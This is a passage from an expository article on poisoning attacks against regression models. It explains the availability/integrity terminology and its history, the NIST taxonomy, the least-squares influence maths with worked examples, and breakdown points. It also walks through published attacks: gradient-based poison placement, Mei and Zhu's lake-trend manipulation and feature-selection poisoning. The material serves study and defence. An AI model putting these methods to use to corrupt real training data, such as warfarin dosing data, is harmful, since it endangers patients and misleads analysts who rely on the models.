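# Availability and Integrity Poisoning Attacks on Regression Models

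## What are availability and integrity attacks on a regression model?

A regression model learns from past cases to predict a number, such as the price of a house or the dose of a drug. In a poisoning attack, someone adds false cases to the training data or alters some of the true ones, so that the trained model predicts differently than it would have with genuine data. Researchers divide such attacks by their aim. An availability attack makes the predictions worse overall, with the goal of making the model unusable. An integrity attack changes some chosen predictions and leaves the rest as they were.

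The terms "availability attack" and "integrity attack" are older than the study of poisoned regression. They come from spam filtering and network intrusion detection, where a prediction is either right or wrong, and they apply less neatly to models that predict numbers.

### How a regression model learns

A hospital might want to predict the weekly dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, that each new patient needs. Too little warfarin raises the risk of clots, and too much raises the risk of bleeding. The hospital has a record for each past patient, made up of features, which are facts such as age and weight, and a response, which is the number to predict. In this case, the response is the dose that turned out to suit that patient.

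A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

f(x) = w · x + b

Here x is the patient's list of features, w is the list of weights (also called coefficients) and b is the constant. With d features, the model consists of d + 1 numbers. If the weight on age is −0.2, for example, each extra year lowers the predicted dose by 0.2 mg for every patient.

Training means choosing those d + 1 numbers so that the predictions come close to the known responses. The gap between a record's response y and the model's prediction is its residual. The usual measure of error is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared residuals over all n records:

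MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Because the errors are squared, one error of 10 mg adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 1 mg, so the fit shifts a good deal to accommodate a record that lies far from it. Squaring also removes the sign, so a prediction 10 mg too high adds the same loss as one 10 mg too low.

Many learners minimise the MSE plus a penalty, λΩ(w), that grows with the size of the weights. The penalty keeps the model from fitting accidents of the training data, and λ sets how much it counts. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, by their own account the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, attacked four common models that differ only in Ω:

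- Ordinary least squares (OLS) has no penalty, so Ω(w) = 0.
- Ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared weights, ½‖w‖₂², which shrinks all of them towards zero.
- LASSO uses the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, which tends to set some of them to exactly zero.
- Elastic net mixes the two, as ρ‖w‖₁ + (1 − ρ)½‖w‖₂², with ρ between 0 and 1 (0.5 in their experiments).

Training is designed to lower the MSE on the training records, so a low MSE on them is little evidence that the model predicts well on other records. Practitioners therefore compute the MSE on a separate test set that they hold back from training. Jagielski and colleagues measure an attack by comparing the poisoned model's test-set MSE with that of a model trained only on clean records.

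### What the attacker knows and controls

Poisoning is a practical concern wherever a model retrains on data that outsiders can supply. Jagielski and colleagues mention VirusTotal, an online platform that collects signs of malicious software and accepts submissions from anyone, including attackers. They also imagine a future in which doctors adjust treatment using data from many patients' devices, so that someone who controlled a few devices could affect every patient by sending false measurements. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, add the example of industrial sensors. Plants tend to buy these from a few suppliers, so an attacker who finds one weakness can compromise many devices with little extra effort.

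A threat model specifies what such an attacker wants, knows and can do. Jagielski and colleagues consider two levels of knowledge. Their white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. Their black-box attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the training data, and must collect a substitute data set and estimate the weights from it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "black-box" more narrowly, as an attack with minimal or no knowledge, and uses "gray-box" for everything between that and full knowledge. It classifies the 2018 attacks as white-box and gray-box. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box assumptions are very strong, but they are useful for testing how a system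 holds up against the worst case.

The attacker's capability consists of how many records they can insert and what those records may contain. With n clean records and p poison records, the training set has n + p records. The attacker's share is described by two easily confused measures. The ratio α is p/n, while the poisoning rate is p/(n + p), which equals α/(1 + α). (The 2018 paper prints the numerator of the rate as n, evidently a typo for p.) If the hospital has 1,000 clean records and the attacker adds 250, α is 0.25 but the poisoning rate is 20%.

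Most earlier work stopped at roughly that 20%. Jagielski and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that an attacker can control only a small fraction of the participants in a crowdsourcing project, or of the packets on a network, and that learning an accurate model may not be feasible at higher rates. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues disagree about sensors, for the reason just given, and allow for attackers who control a significant fraction of the data. The plausible share depends on where the data come from, so both can be right.

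Jagielski and colleagues rescale every feature and response to lie between 0 and 1 and let the attacker give the poisoned points any values in that range. In the hospital example, the attacker may not invent a patient on a negative dose or on ten times the highest dose in the files, since a crude check would catch either, but may invent a frail 90-year-old on the highest dose in the files. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish attackers who can alter only the responses, only the features, or both. Like most studies of attacks on regression, theirs assumes the attacker can alter both.

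### Where the two labels come from

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) considered a program that classifies network events as normal or as intrusions, and described attacks on such a learner along three axes. The first is influence, meaning whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only probes the trained system. The second is the type of security violation, which can be against integrity or availability. An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal, producing false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false alarms and misses, that the system becomes "effectively unusable". The third is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks on a particular point to indiscriminate attacks on a very general class of points.

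Integrity first meant that something harmful passed as harmless, and it had no special connection with precision. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) treats the axes as independent, which gives at least eight classes of attack, and illustrates them with spam. In an integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might first send innocent mail reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, so it learns that such words are harmless and later lets the spam through. In an availability attack, the attacker instead sends spam stuffed with ordinary words, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail. Either kind can be targeted or indiscriminate.

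*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of a targeted availability attack, a combination that now sounds odd. It describes two attacks on SpamBayes, a real spam filter. In the dictionary attack, the attacker's messages contain a huge vocabulary, so that almost any later email looks suspicious. In the focused attack, the attacker guesses the words of one particular legitimate email and gets that one blocked. An unscrupulous business owner might do this to keep orders from reaching a competitor. The paper classes both as availability attacks, the first indiscriminate and the second targeted. It also adds privacy, the theft of information from the learner, as a further kind of violation.

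None of this covered regression. Barreno and colleagues confined their 2010 analysis to two classes and left real-valued outputs to future work.

### How the axes merged

The definition of an integrity violation then narrowed. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) defines it as giving the adversary access to whatever the classifier protects, which is close to the original meaning. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) and the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) add the condition that the malicious activity evades detection without compromising normal system operation. Both works still treat targeted versus indiscriminate as a separate distinction, but requiring an integrity attack to leave normal operation intact makes it partly targeted by definition.

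Jagielski and colleagues went the other half. For them an availability attack sets out "to affect prediction results indiscriminately", which amounts to a denial of service. An integrity attack sets out "to cause specific mis-predictions at test time", subject to the condition of "preserving the predictions on the other test samples". Specificity has become part of both definitions, and the idea of something harmful passing as harmless has gone. Applied to the old spam examples, the new definitions move one case to the other side and leave another without a home:

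| Attack on a spam filter | In the 2010 scheme | Under the 2018 definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Block most legitimate mail | Availability, indiscriminate | Availability |
| Block one competitor's mail | Availability, targeted | Integrity |
| Let one chosen spam message through | Integrity, targeted | Integrity |
| Let through any one of many spam variants | Integrity, indiscriminate | Neither fits well |

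The merged sense is now more common. Cinà's doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning* (2022/23), has separate sections on "indiscriminate (availability)", "targeted (integrity)" and "backdoor (integrity)" poisoning. A backdoor attack takes effect only on inputs that carry a pattern the attacker chose. *Truth Serum* (2022) makes the same split, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues treat the paired words as synonyms for regression. Some papers even attribute the new sense to the older source. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) cites Barreno and colleagues' 2010 article for a distinction between reducing overall performance and planting hidden behaviour, but that article drew a different distinction. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) still keeps the two axes separate, so readers have to check which sense of "integrity" a paper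 uses.

There is a further wrinkle in the 2018 definitions, and it concerns the mathematics. Jagielski and colleagues write both attacks as one problem. The attacker chooses the poison records D_p so as to

maximise W(D′, θ_p), where θ_p minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ).

L is the learner's loss, the MSE plus the penalty, on the clean training records D_tr together with the poison. θ_p is the weights and constant learned from that data, and W is the attacker's measure of damage on a set of clean cases D′. This is a bilevel optimisation, an optimisation with another inside it, because the attacker has to anticipate how the poison will change θ_p. The two attacks differ only in D′. An availability attack uses a general sample of cases, while an integrity attack uses the points whose predictions the attacker wants to spoil.

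The formula leaves out the condition that the other predictions be preserved. W doesn't penalise an attacker who maximises the error on one patient for changing the predictions for others, so the attack may well ruin the whole model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the same construction and leave out the same condition. To meet the definition, W would need a term that penalises changes to the other predictions. Jagielski and colleagues say that their derivation would also work for integrity attacks, but they tested only availability attacks and left integrity attacks to future work.

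### The NIST categories

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, dates from March 2025. For models that make predictions rather than generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues first sort attacks by the type of security violation: availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise. Their four categories of poisoning follow a framework from *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers that deals mostly with computer vision.

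Availability poisoning typically degrades the model's predictions on all samples. Targeted poisoning changes the predictions on a small number of samples, and includes subpopulation poisoning, which affects all samples that share certain features. Backdoor poisoning affects inputs that contain the attacker's pattern, so the attacker needs some control over the inputs at the time of use as well as over the training data. Targeted and backdoor poisoning are both integrity violations. Model poisoning can violate either availability or integrity, but the attacker changes the model's parameters directly rather than through the data.

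The index of categories lists clean-label poisoning, where the attacker cannot choose the labels, under availability and integrity alike. That is sensible, because it describes what the attacker can do and says nothing about why. (NIST reported in June 2025 that the page on which Vassilev and colleagues begin this index contains an error, which a later revision is to correct.)

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists linear regression as a target of availability poisoning, but it describes integrity attacks only in terms of misclassification. Vassilev and colleagues also note that researchers had tested nearly all the individually targeted attacks they list only on images. The concept of an integrity attack on a regression model therefore comes largely from extending the one for classifiers, which is not straightforward.

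### When the prediction is a number

Suppose the hospital tests its warfarin model on 1,000 patients and finds an MSE of 25, which corresponds to a typical error of 5 mg a week, with the errors averaging out to zero. An availability attack then raises every predicted dose by 20 mg. The MSE rises by 20², to 425, and the hospital would see at once from its routine checks that something was badly wrong. (Jagielski and colleagues report damage on this scale: on real warfarin data, one of their attacks changed the doses of three quarters of the patients by 93.49% on average.) Suppose instead that the attacker wants to harm one particular patient, whose dose the clean model had exactly right, and manages to raise that dose by 20 mg while leaving the other 999 alone. The squared error of 400, spread over 1,000 patients, adds only 0.4 to the MSE, and nobody would notice a rise from 25 to 25.4.

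There is no natural border between these extremes. The same 20 mg error adds about 20 to the MSE if the attacker targets a group of 50 patients over the age of 85, and about 200 if the target is half the hospital's patients. Barreno and colleagues called specificity a spectrum in 2006, and with numerical errors the MSE rises along that spectrum as the target group grows.

A spam filter can be wrong about a given message in only one way, but a predicted dose can be too high or too low. The MSE does not distinguish the two. If the availability attack had lowered every dose by 20 mg, the MSE would also have been 425. An attacker who maximises the MSE will push predictions in whichever direction increases it more. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call this an error-generic attack, and contrast it with an error-specific attack, which aims at a particular kind of error, such as overestimating the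 response. The terms come from *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, which used them to distinguish attackers who want an image put in one particular wrong class from those who accept any wrong class. In regression, an error-specific attacker might minimise (f(x) − t)² to bring the prediction for patient x as close as possible to a chosen dose t.

This choice is separate from the choice between availability and integrity, although published attacks on regression have mostly been error-generic. A poisoner with a grudge against one patient may not care whether that patient's dose is too high or too low. A dishonest supplier of warfarin would want everyone's dose to rise, but only slightly, so that doctors keep using the model. The supplier's attack doesn't fit the 2018 scheme well. It counts as an availability attack because it is indiscriminate, but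 the supplier doesn't want to cause a denial of service.

Regression changes the attacker's methods as well as the aims. In a two-class problem, a false record can carry only one of two labels, and earlier optimised attacks on classifiers fixed the label at the start and adjusted only the features. In regression, the attacker can also tune the response within the permitted range. Jagielski and colleagues adjust the response and the features together, and count this among the main improvements in their attack.

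Finally, an attack can target a model's coefficients instead of its predictions. People often fit a linear model to read its coefficients. For example, a medical researcher may want to know how much the right dose of warfarin falls with age, and never use the model on a patient. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that attacks on specific parameters of a linear model exist. Changing the weight on age from −0.2 to +0.2 would reverse the researcher's conclusion. Neither of the 2018 definitions covers this, since both are only about predictions, though the predictions would suffer too. If the rest of the model stayed the same, the predicted dose would rise by 32 mg for a patient of 80 and by 8 mg for a patient of 20. Every patient's predicted dose depends on the same d + 1 parameters, so requiring an integrity attack to change one patient's dose and preserve everybody else's is a strong demand.

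## How far can a few false records move a least-squares fit?

One false record can shift all d + 1 parameters of a linear model. For ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, a short formula gives the exact size of the shift.

### The effect of one record

Write each clean record's features as a list that starts with a 1, which stands for the constant, and stack the n lists as the rows of a matrix X. Let y be the column of responses and θ = (b, w) the constant and the weights. Least squares picks the θ that satisfies

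X′Xθ = X′y,

where X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped. These equations make the residuals add up to zero, both as they stand and after multiplication by any one feature. They have a single solution as long as the clean records vary enough to make X′X invertible.

Now the attacker adds a record with features x_c (again starting with a 1) and response y_c. Each side of the equation gains a term, and the poisoned parameters θ_p satisfy

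(X′X + x_c x_c′)θ_p = X′y + x_c y_c.

Let e = y_c − x_c′θ, the new record's residual under the clean fit. Subtracting (X′X + x_c x_c′)θ from both sides leaves

(X′X + x_c x_c′)(θ_p − θ) = x_c e.

Try a solution of the form θ_p − θ = k(X′X)⁻¹x_c, with k an unknown number. The left side becomes k(1 + h)x_c, where h = x_c′(X′X)⁻¹x_c. So k = e/(1 + h), and

θ_p − θ = (X′X)⁻¹x_c · e/(1 + h).

The residual e is how far the false response is from what the clean model predicts. If the attacker doubles that distance, every parameter moves twice as far. A record with e = 0 does not change the parameters, whatever its feature values.

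The vector (X′X)⁻¹x_c determines how the shift divides among the constant and the weights. It depends on the positions of the records but not on their responses. The matrix X′X is large in directions where the clean records are many and widely spread, so its inverse is small there. The parameters therefore move most in directions where the clean data contain little information.

The number h is the record's leverage, which measures how unusual its features are compared with those of the clean records. With a single feature it works out as

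h = 1/n + (x_c − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of the clean xᵢ. It is lowest, at 1/n, for a record in the middle of the data, and rises with the square of the distance from the middle. (Textbooks usually compute leverage after the record has joined the data, which gives h/(1 + h) and never exceeds 1.)

Dividing by 1 + h accounts for the line moving towards the false record during the refit. This shrinks the record's residual from e to e/(1 + h), so a record with high leverage looks less out of place after the refit than before.

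Leverage also depends on the number of features. It averages (d + 1)/n across n clean records with d features, or about 0.001 for 1,460 records with one feature. The house-price data that Jagielski and colleagues used has 1,460 houses and 275 features after processing. If none of those features were redundant, a false record that copied a random house's features would have a leverage of about 0.19, or roughly three times that if the learner trained on only a third of the houses.

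To measure the damage overall, take the change in each clean record's prediction, square it and average. The changes are X(θ_p − θ), so the average is

(1/n)(θ_p − θ)′X′X(θ_p − θ) = e²h/(n(1 + h)²).

The middle X′X cancels one of the two inverses, leaving a single h in the numerator. For ordinary least squares, the result also equals the increase in MSE on the clean training records, because the cross-terms involving the clean residuals vanish. Jagielski and colleagues likewise treat the two quantities as interchangeable goals for an attacker.

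For a given e, the damage is greatest at h = 1, where it equals e²/(4n). Leverage above 1 reduces the damage because the false record is then so far from the clean ones that a slight tilt brings the line most of the way to it and barely changes the clean predictions.

### A worked example

Suppose five clean records lie exactly on the line y = 0.25 + 0.5x, at x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The attacker adds a record at x = 1 with response 0, where the clean model predicts 0.75.

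1. The x values add up to 2.5 and their squares to 1.875, so X′X has rows (5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.875). Its inverse has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1.6).
2. With x_c = (1, 1), (X′X)⁻¹x_c = (−0.2, 0.8). Adding the two entries gives the leverage, h = 0.6.
3. The residual is e = 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and e/(1 + h) = −0.75/1.6 = −0.46875.
4. The constant changes by −0.2 × −0.46875 = 0.09375, and the slope by 0.8 × −0.46875 = −0.375.

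The new line is y = 0.34375 + 0.125x, with a quarter of the original slope. The predictions at the five clean points change by 0.09375, 0, −0.09375, −0.1875 and −0.28125. The average of their squares is about 0.0264, which matches the formula's value of 0.5625 × 0.6/(5 × 2.56). Its square root gives a typical change of about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Only the prediction at x = 0.25 is unchanged. The position of the false record determines that point, so the attacker did not choose it separately.

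A false record at x = 0.5 with response 0 changes the fit much less. Its leverage is only 0.2 and its residual is −0.5, so the whole line drops by 0.083 without changing slope, and the mean squared change is 0.0069. If the attacker has to keep both values between 0 and 1, the most damaging choices are (1, 0) and its mirror image (0, 1), both at corners of the permitted square. Jagielski and colleagues also found that the most effective poison records lie near corners. With hundreds of features there are far too many corners to try, so their main attack uses gradients to search for effective records.

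### The breakdown point

If the response has no limits, the attacker does not need to run a search. In the example, each unit change in the false response changes the prediction at x = 1 by h/(1 + h) = 0.375, so a response of −1,000 moves that prediction from 0.75 to about −375. Adding clean records lowers the leverage but never to zero, so a sufficiently extreme response can still move the line any distance.

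Statisticians knew about this weakness long before anyone studied poisoning. They usually measure it by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far from where it should be. Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). In his *Discussion of “Breakdown and Groups” by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), he recalled using a straight line to approximate the effect of small amounts of contamination and wanting to know how far he could trust that approximation. His rule of thumb was that it is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half.

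Hampel's definition of the breakdown point describes the limit as the sample grows. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a version for finite samples in 1983, and Rousseeuw applied it to regression in *Least Median of Squares Regression* (1984). In this version, the breakdown point is m/n, where m is the smallest number of the n records that must be replaced with arbitrary values for the estimate to move without limit. For least squares, one replaced record is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which tends to zero as the data set grows. If the attacker adds a record instead of replacing one, the fraction is 1/(n + 1), which also tends to zero.

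An average has the same defect. The median does not, since its breakdown point is about one half, as Davies and Gather (2007) show in *The Breakdown Point*. Minimising absolute residuals generalises the median to regression, but Rousseeuw explains that its breakdown point is still zero in the limit. Although it protects against extreme responses, a record with extreme features has enough leverage to pull the line away from the other records. An attacker who can alter only responses would therefore find such a model much harder to break than one who can also alter features.

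Later estimators gave less weight to records with unusual features, but their breakdown point was at most 1/(k + 1) for a model with k coefficients. This limit is a third for a simple line and less than half a percent for the house-price model, which has 276 coefficients. Rousseeuw's own estimator minimises the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum and reaches nearly 50%. No method can do better in general, because when more than half the records are bad, nothing in the data distinguishes them from the good ones. Trimmed estimators, which fit only the records with the smallest residuals, come from the same research.

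Bad points can seriously distort a fit even when the estimator has a high breakdown point. Rousseeuw generated 30 good points around the line y = 2 + x and added a cluster of 20 bad ones centred on (7, 2), to the right of the rest. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47 instead of 1. The repeated median, an older method with a breakdown point of 50%, gave 0.30, and Rousseeuw's estimator gave 0.97. The repeated median had not broken down, since moving the cluster further away would shift its line only a little more, but its slope was still far from the true value.

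### When the values must stay in a range

Most poisoning studies do not allow the response of −1,000. In the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, for example, every feature and response must lie between 0 and 1. This limits the residual of any single record, so least squares cannot break down in the statisticians' sense.

The poisoned parameters minimise the total squared error over the clean and poison records together, so this total is no higher than it would be under the old parameters. Under the old parameters, the total is the squared error on the clean records plus the sum of e² over the poison records, where e is a poison record's residual. The squared error on the clean records can therefore rise by at most that sum. Per clean record, the rise is at most α times the largest e², where α is the ratio of poison to clean records. This limit applies only to the clean training records.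 The error can rise by more on a test record with features that few training records share.

So the attacker's budget matters in a way that it doesn't when values are unlimited. With m copies of the same false record, the derivation above gives

θ_p − θ = (X′X)⁻¹x_c · me/(1 + mh),

and a mean squared change of e²m²h/(n(1 + mh)²). Suppose the learner has 1,000 clean records, 200 at each of the five positions in the example. The leverage of a record at x = 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.003, and the attacker has to add many copies of (1, 0) to have much effect:

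| Copies of (1, 0) | Poisoning rate | Slope (clean: 0.5) | Mean squared change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.497 | 0.0000017 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.471 | 0.00016 |
| 50 | 4.8% | 0.370 | 0.0032 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.269 | 0.0100 |
| 250 | 20% | 0.071 | 0.0344 |

At first, ten times as many copies do almost a hundred times the damage, because the predictions move nearly ten times as far and the damage measure squares that movement. Later the growth slows, because the line is already closer to the false record and each new copy has less effect. With unlimited copies, the line would pass through (1, 0). The damage in this example depends on the ratio α, not the raw count, so it takes 200 copies to reproduce the damage that one false record did to five clean ones.

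The breakdown point doesn't capture any of this, because it is only the share of bad data at which the damage becomes unlimited. The whole curve of damage against that share is more useful. Hampel defined such a curve in his thesis just before the breakdown point, and statisticians later named it the bias function. It gives the damage from the worst attack at each share, whereas the table shows the damage from one particular attack.

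Copies also make the false records harder to spot. In the original example with five clean records, two copies of (1, 0) are enough to turn the slope slightly negative. Each copy then has a residual of −0.34, while the genuine record at x = 1 has a residual of 0.41. Deleting the record with the largest residual would therefore remove a genuine one. In Rousseeuw's simulation, too, the largest least-squares residuals belonged to good points.

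### What ridge regularisation can and cannot do

Ridge regression penalises large weights by minimising the sum of squared residuals plus c times the sum of the squared weights. (If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, added to the MSE, then c is nλ/2.) If c stays fixed when the false record is added, the one-record formula still holds once c is added to each diagonal entry of X′X that corresponds to a weight and e is replaced by the residual under the clean ridge fit.

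The extra c lowers the leverage of every record away from the average of the clean features. This matters most where there are few clean records. If only four houses in a data set have a certain type of roof and one of them is a false record, that record has a leverage of at least 1/4 under ordinary least squares, however many other houses there are. A large enough c lowers that leverage below 1/4.

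But the shift remains proportional to e. If the response has no limit, one record can still move a ridge model as far as the attacker wants, so the breakdown point stays at 1/n. If it does have a limit, ridge makes each poison record less effective, but the attacker can compensate by adding more. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) derives a similar result for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between records and can fit curves. When m near-identical poison records dominate the change at a chosen point, their effect on the prediction is proportional to m/(nλ + km), where k is the similarity of a poison record to itself. The effect grows in proportion to m at first, then levels off. A larger λ slows the rise but doesn't change the final level.

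The penalty also adds error. In the five-record example, c = 0.625 halves the clean slope, giving y = 0.375 + 0.25x. Adding (1, 0) then flattens the line to about 0.375 + 0.071x. The mean squared change is 0.012, less than half the change the same record caused in ordinary least squares. Measured against the true responses, however, the poisoned ridge model has a higher MSE than the poisoned model with no penalty, 0.031 compared with 0.026, because the penalty had already flattened the line before the attacker flattened it further. The penalty would have counteracted an attack that made the line steeper.

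Ridge regression also offered little protection on real data with all values kept between 0 and 1. On the house price data, the strongest attack by Jagielski and colleagues raised its MSE to about 60 times that of the clean model.

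## Who first attacked regression training data, and how?

Statisticians such as Hampel and Rousseeuw studied how bad records affect a fitted model, whether the records came from a faulty instrument or a saboteur. Security researchers instead calculated which records would most damage a given learner. They started with classifiers, and most of their mathematics carried over to regression.

### Searching for the worst record

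In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. The boundary's position depends only on the records closest to it and those on its wrong side. The attacker adds one false record with a fixed label and looks for the feature values that most increase the error on a separate validation set.

The boundary shifts whenever the false record moves, which makes the attack difficult. Biggio and colleagues showed that the boundary shifts smoothly as long as the same records keep determining it, and they derived a formula for the rate of change. Their attacker copies a genuine record, flips its label, and finds the small change to the copy's features that would raise the validation loss fastest. The attacker makes that change, retrains the classifier, and repeats until the gains are negligible.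 This method, gradient ascent, can get stuck at a local peak, where every small move reduces the damage even though a more distant position would cause more.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the example runs, one added image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping a label without moving the record did much less damage. With a straight boundary, the damage could grow without limit as the false record moved away, so they had to confine the record to a box. On artificial data, the search ended in a corner of the box.

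This is an availability attack in both the old and the new sense, because the attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible, regardless of which ones.

### Teaching a learner the wrong model

An attacker may instead want the learner to learn a particular wrong model. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines machine teaching as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. Its original purpose was to educate human students. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, treat the attacker as the teacher.

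Their attacker starts from the genuine training set D₀ and changes it into D so as to

minimise R(θ_D) + E(D, D₀), where θ_D minimises L(D, θ).

R measures how far the learned model is from the one the attacker wants, and E measures the attacker's effort, or how much they have changed the data. Mei and Zhu include E because larger changes are easier to detect. The attacker knows the learning algorithm completely.

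The problem has two levels, like the 2018 formula, and such problems are hard to solve in general. Mei and Zhu reduce it to one level for learners with a convex loss, which has no false minima to get stuck in. In the simplest case, where the learner's parameters have no constraints, the reduction works as follows:

1. Let g(D, θ) be the gradient of the learner's loss, meaning the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter. The learner has reached its minimum exactly when g(D, θ) = 0.
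2. The attacker can therefore replace "θ_D minimises L" with that equation, which turns the inner optimisation into an ordinary constraint.
3. A small change dD in the data must leave g at zero, so the parameters have to change by dθ = −(∂g/∂θ)⁻¹(∂g/∂D)dD.
4. Combining this with the effect of θ on R gives the direction in which to change the data. The attacker takes a step, retrains and repeats.

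The procedure is the same for learners with constraints, but they need a longer list of conditions, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The method also requires data that can vary continuously, so it covers changes to features or numerical responses but not to class labels.

Two of the three experiments attacked classifiers. In one, the attacker altered the features of 1,600 wines so that only alcohol seemed to matter for quality. In the other, the attacker made a spam filter ignore the word "credit". The third experiment attacked ordinary least squares.

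### The lake that stopped warming

The regression data consist of 101 records, which give the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. Least squares, with the year as the only feature, fits a slope of −0.1, a loss of about one frozen day per decade. Mei and Zhu imagine an attacker who wants to hide this warming trend by raising the slope to zero. The attacker may change the frozen-day counts but not the years, and adds no records.

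No search is necessary, because least squares has an explicit solution. If the attacker adds δᵢ to the response for year xᵢ, the slope changes by

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)δᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average year, 1950. The sum in the denominator is 85,850. The attacker needs this expression to equal 0.1, and many sets of changes achieve that. The cheapest set depends on how the attacker measures effort.

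If effort is the sum of the squared changes, large changes take disproportionately more effort, so the solution spreads the changes across the records, with δᵢ = 0.1(xᵢ − 1950). The attacker subtracts five days from the count for 1900, adds five to the count for 2000 and makes proportionally smaller changes in between, leaving only the 1950 record unchanged.

If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the attack that takes the least effort changes only the record that affects the slope most per day of change. Mei and Zhu's solution raises the count for 2000 and leaves the other hundred counts unchanged. With the rounded slope of −0.1, the formula gives a rise of about 172 days. Cutting the 1900 count by 172 days would flatten the line equally well, but would almost certainly make the number of frozen days negative. The total change is smaller than the 255 days of the spread-out attack,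 although the sum of squares is more than 30 times as large.

Mei and Zhu point out that an analyst could look for the second attack by checking extreme records. The attack moves the count for 2000 about 165 days further above the fitted line, which is hard to miss. The spread-out attack subtracts the fitted trend from the data, so each record's residual around the new flat line is exactly what it was around the old sloping one. A defence based only on residuals therefore cannot detect it. However, this attack requires a poisoning rate of 99%, counting altered records as poison, compared with 1% for the other. An attacker who controls the archive could manage that, but not one who can only submit a few new records.

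The lake attack targets a coefficient, so neither of the 2018 definitions covers it. It changes almost every prediction, but the spread-out version moves the line by at most five days between 1900 and 2000, and typically by about three, which is hardly a denial of service. Under the older definitions it might count as an integrity attack, since something unwelcome goes unnoticed.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, offer two terms that fit this case better. In an attractive attack, the attacker has a specific target model in mind, while in a repulsive attack the attacker only wants the learned model to be as far as possible from the original. Their example of an attractive attack reverses the sign of one coefficient, such as the one for whether a patient received a vaccine, and keeps the rest unchanged to mislead an expert who reads the model.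 They tried this on two breast tumour classifiers, flipping training labels to try to reverse the weight on one of nine features.

### Poisoning the choice of features

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, came closer to the methods of 2018. They attacked LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, but used all three as classifiers to detect malicious software in PDF files. Each model fits a linear function by penalised least squares, as in regression, to labels of +1 for malicious files and −1 for harmless ones. It then classifies a new file by the sign of the function's output.

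Practitioners also use LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net to select features. LASSO sets many weights to exactly zero, and with any of the three, a practitioner can rank features by the size of their weights and keep the top few. Xiao and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could corrupt this selection.

The attacker adds records with fixed labels and adjusts their features by gradient ascent, one record at a time, cycling through them until the damage stops growing. The attacker measures damage with the learner's own objective, the squared error plus the penalty, on an unpoisoned copy of the data, and so doesn't need to collect a separate validation set.

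As with Mei and Zhu, the gradient comes from the optimality conditions. But the LASSO penalty has a kink wherever a weight is zero, where its slope could be any value from −1 to 1. With many zero weights, the attacker would face an enormous number of possible directions. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the trained model determines which value is correct. At the minimum, the slope of the penalty must exactly cancel the slope of the squared error, so the attacker can find the value by computing the slope of the squared error from the residuals and dividing by −λ.

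For features, Xiao and colleagues counted 114 keywords that appear in the structure of PDF files, capped each count at 20, and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and averaged over five random splits. At a poisoning rate of 20%, or 75 added files, LASSO's classification error rose from about 2% to about 20%. The elastic net and ridge regression did slightly better. Adding random copies of training files with flipped labels did far less harm. An attacker working from a substitute sample of 300 files did about as well as one who knew the real training data.

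The effect on feature selection appeared much sooner. To measure it, Xiao and colleagues compared the top k features chosen with and without poisoning, using an index that corrects for chance:

I = (rd − k²)/(k(d − k)).

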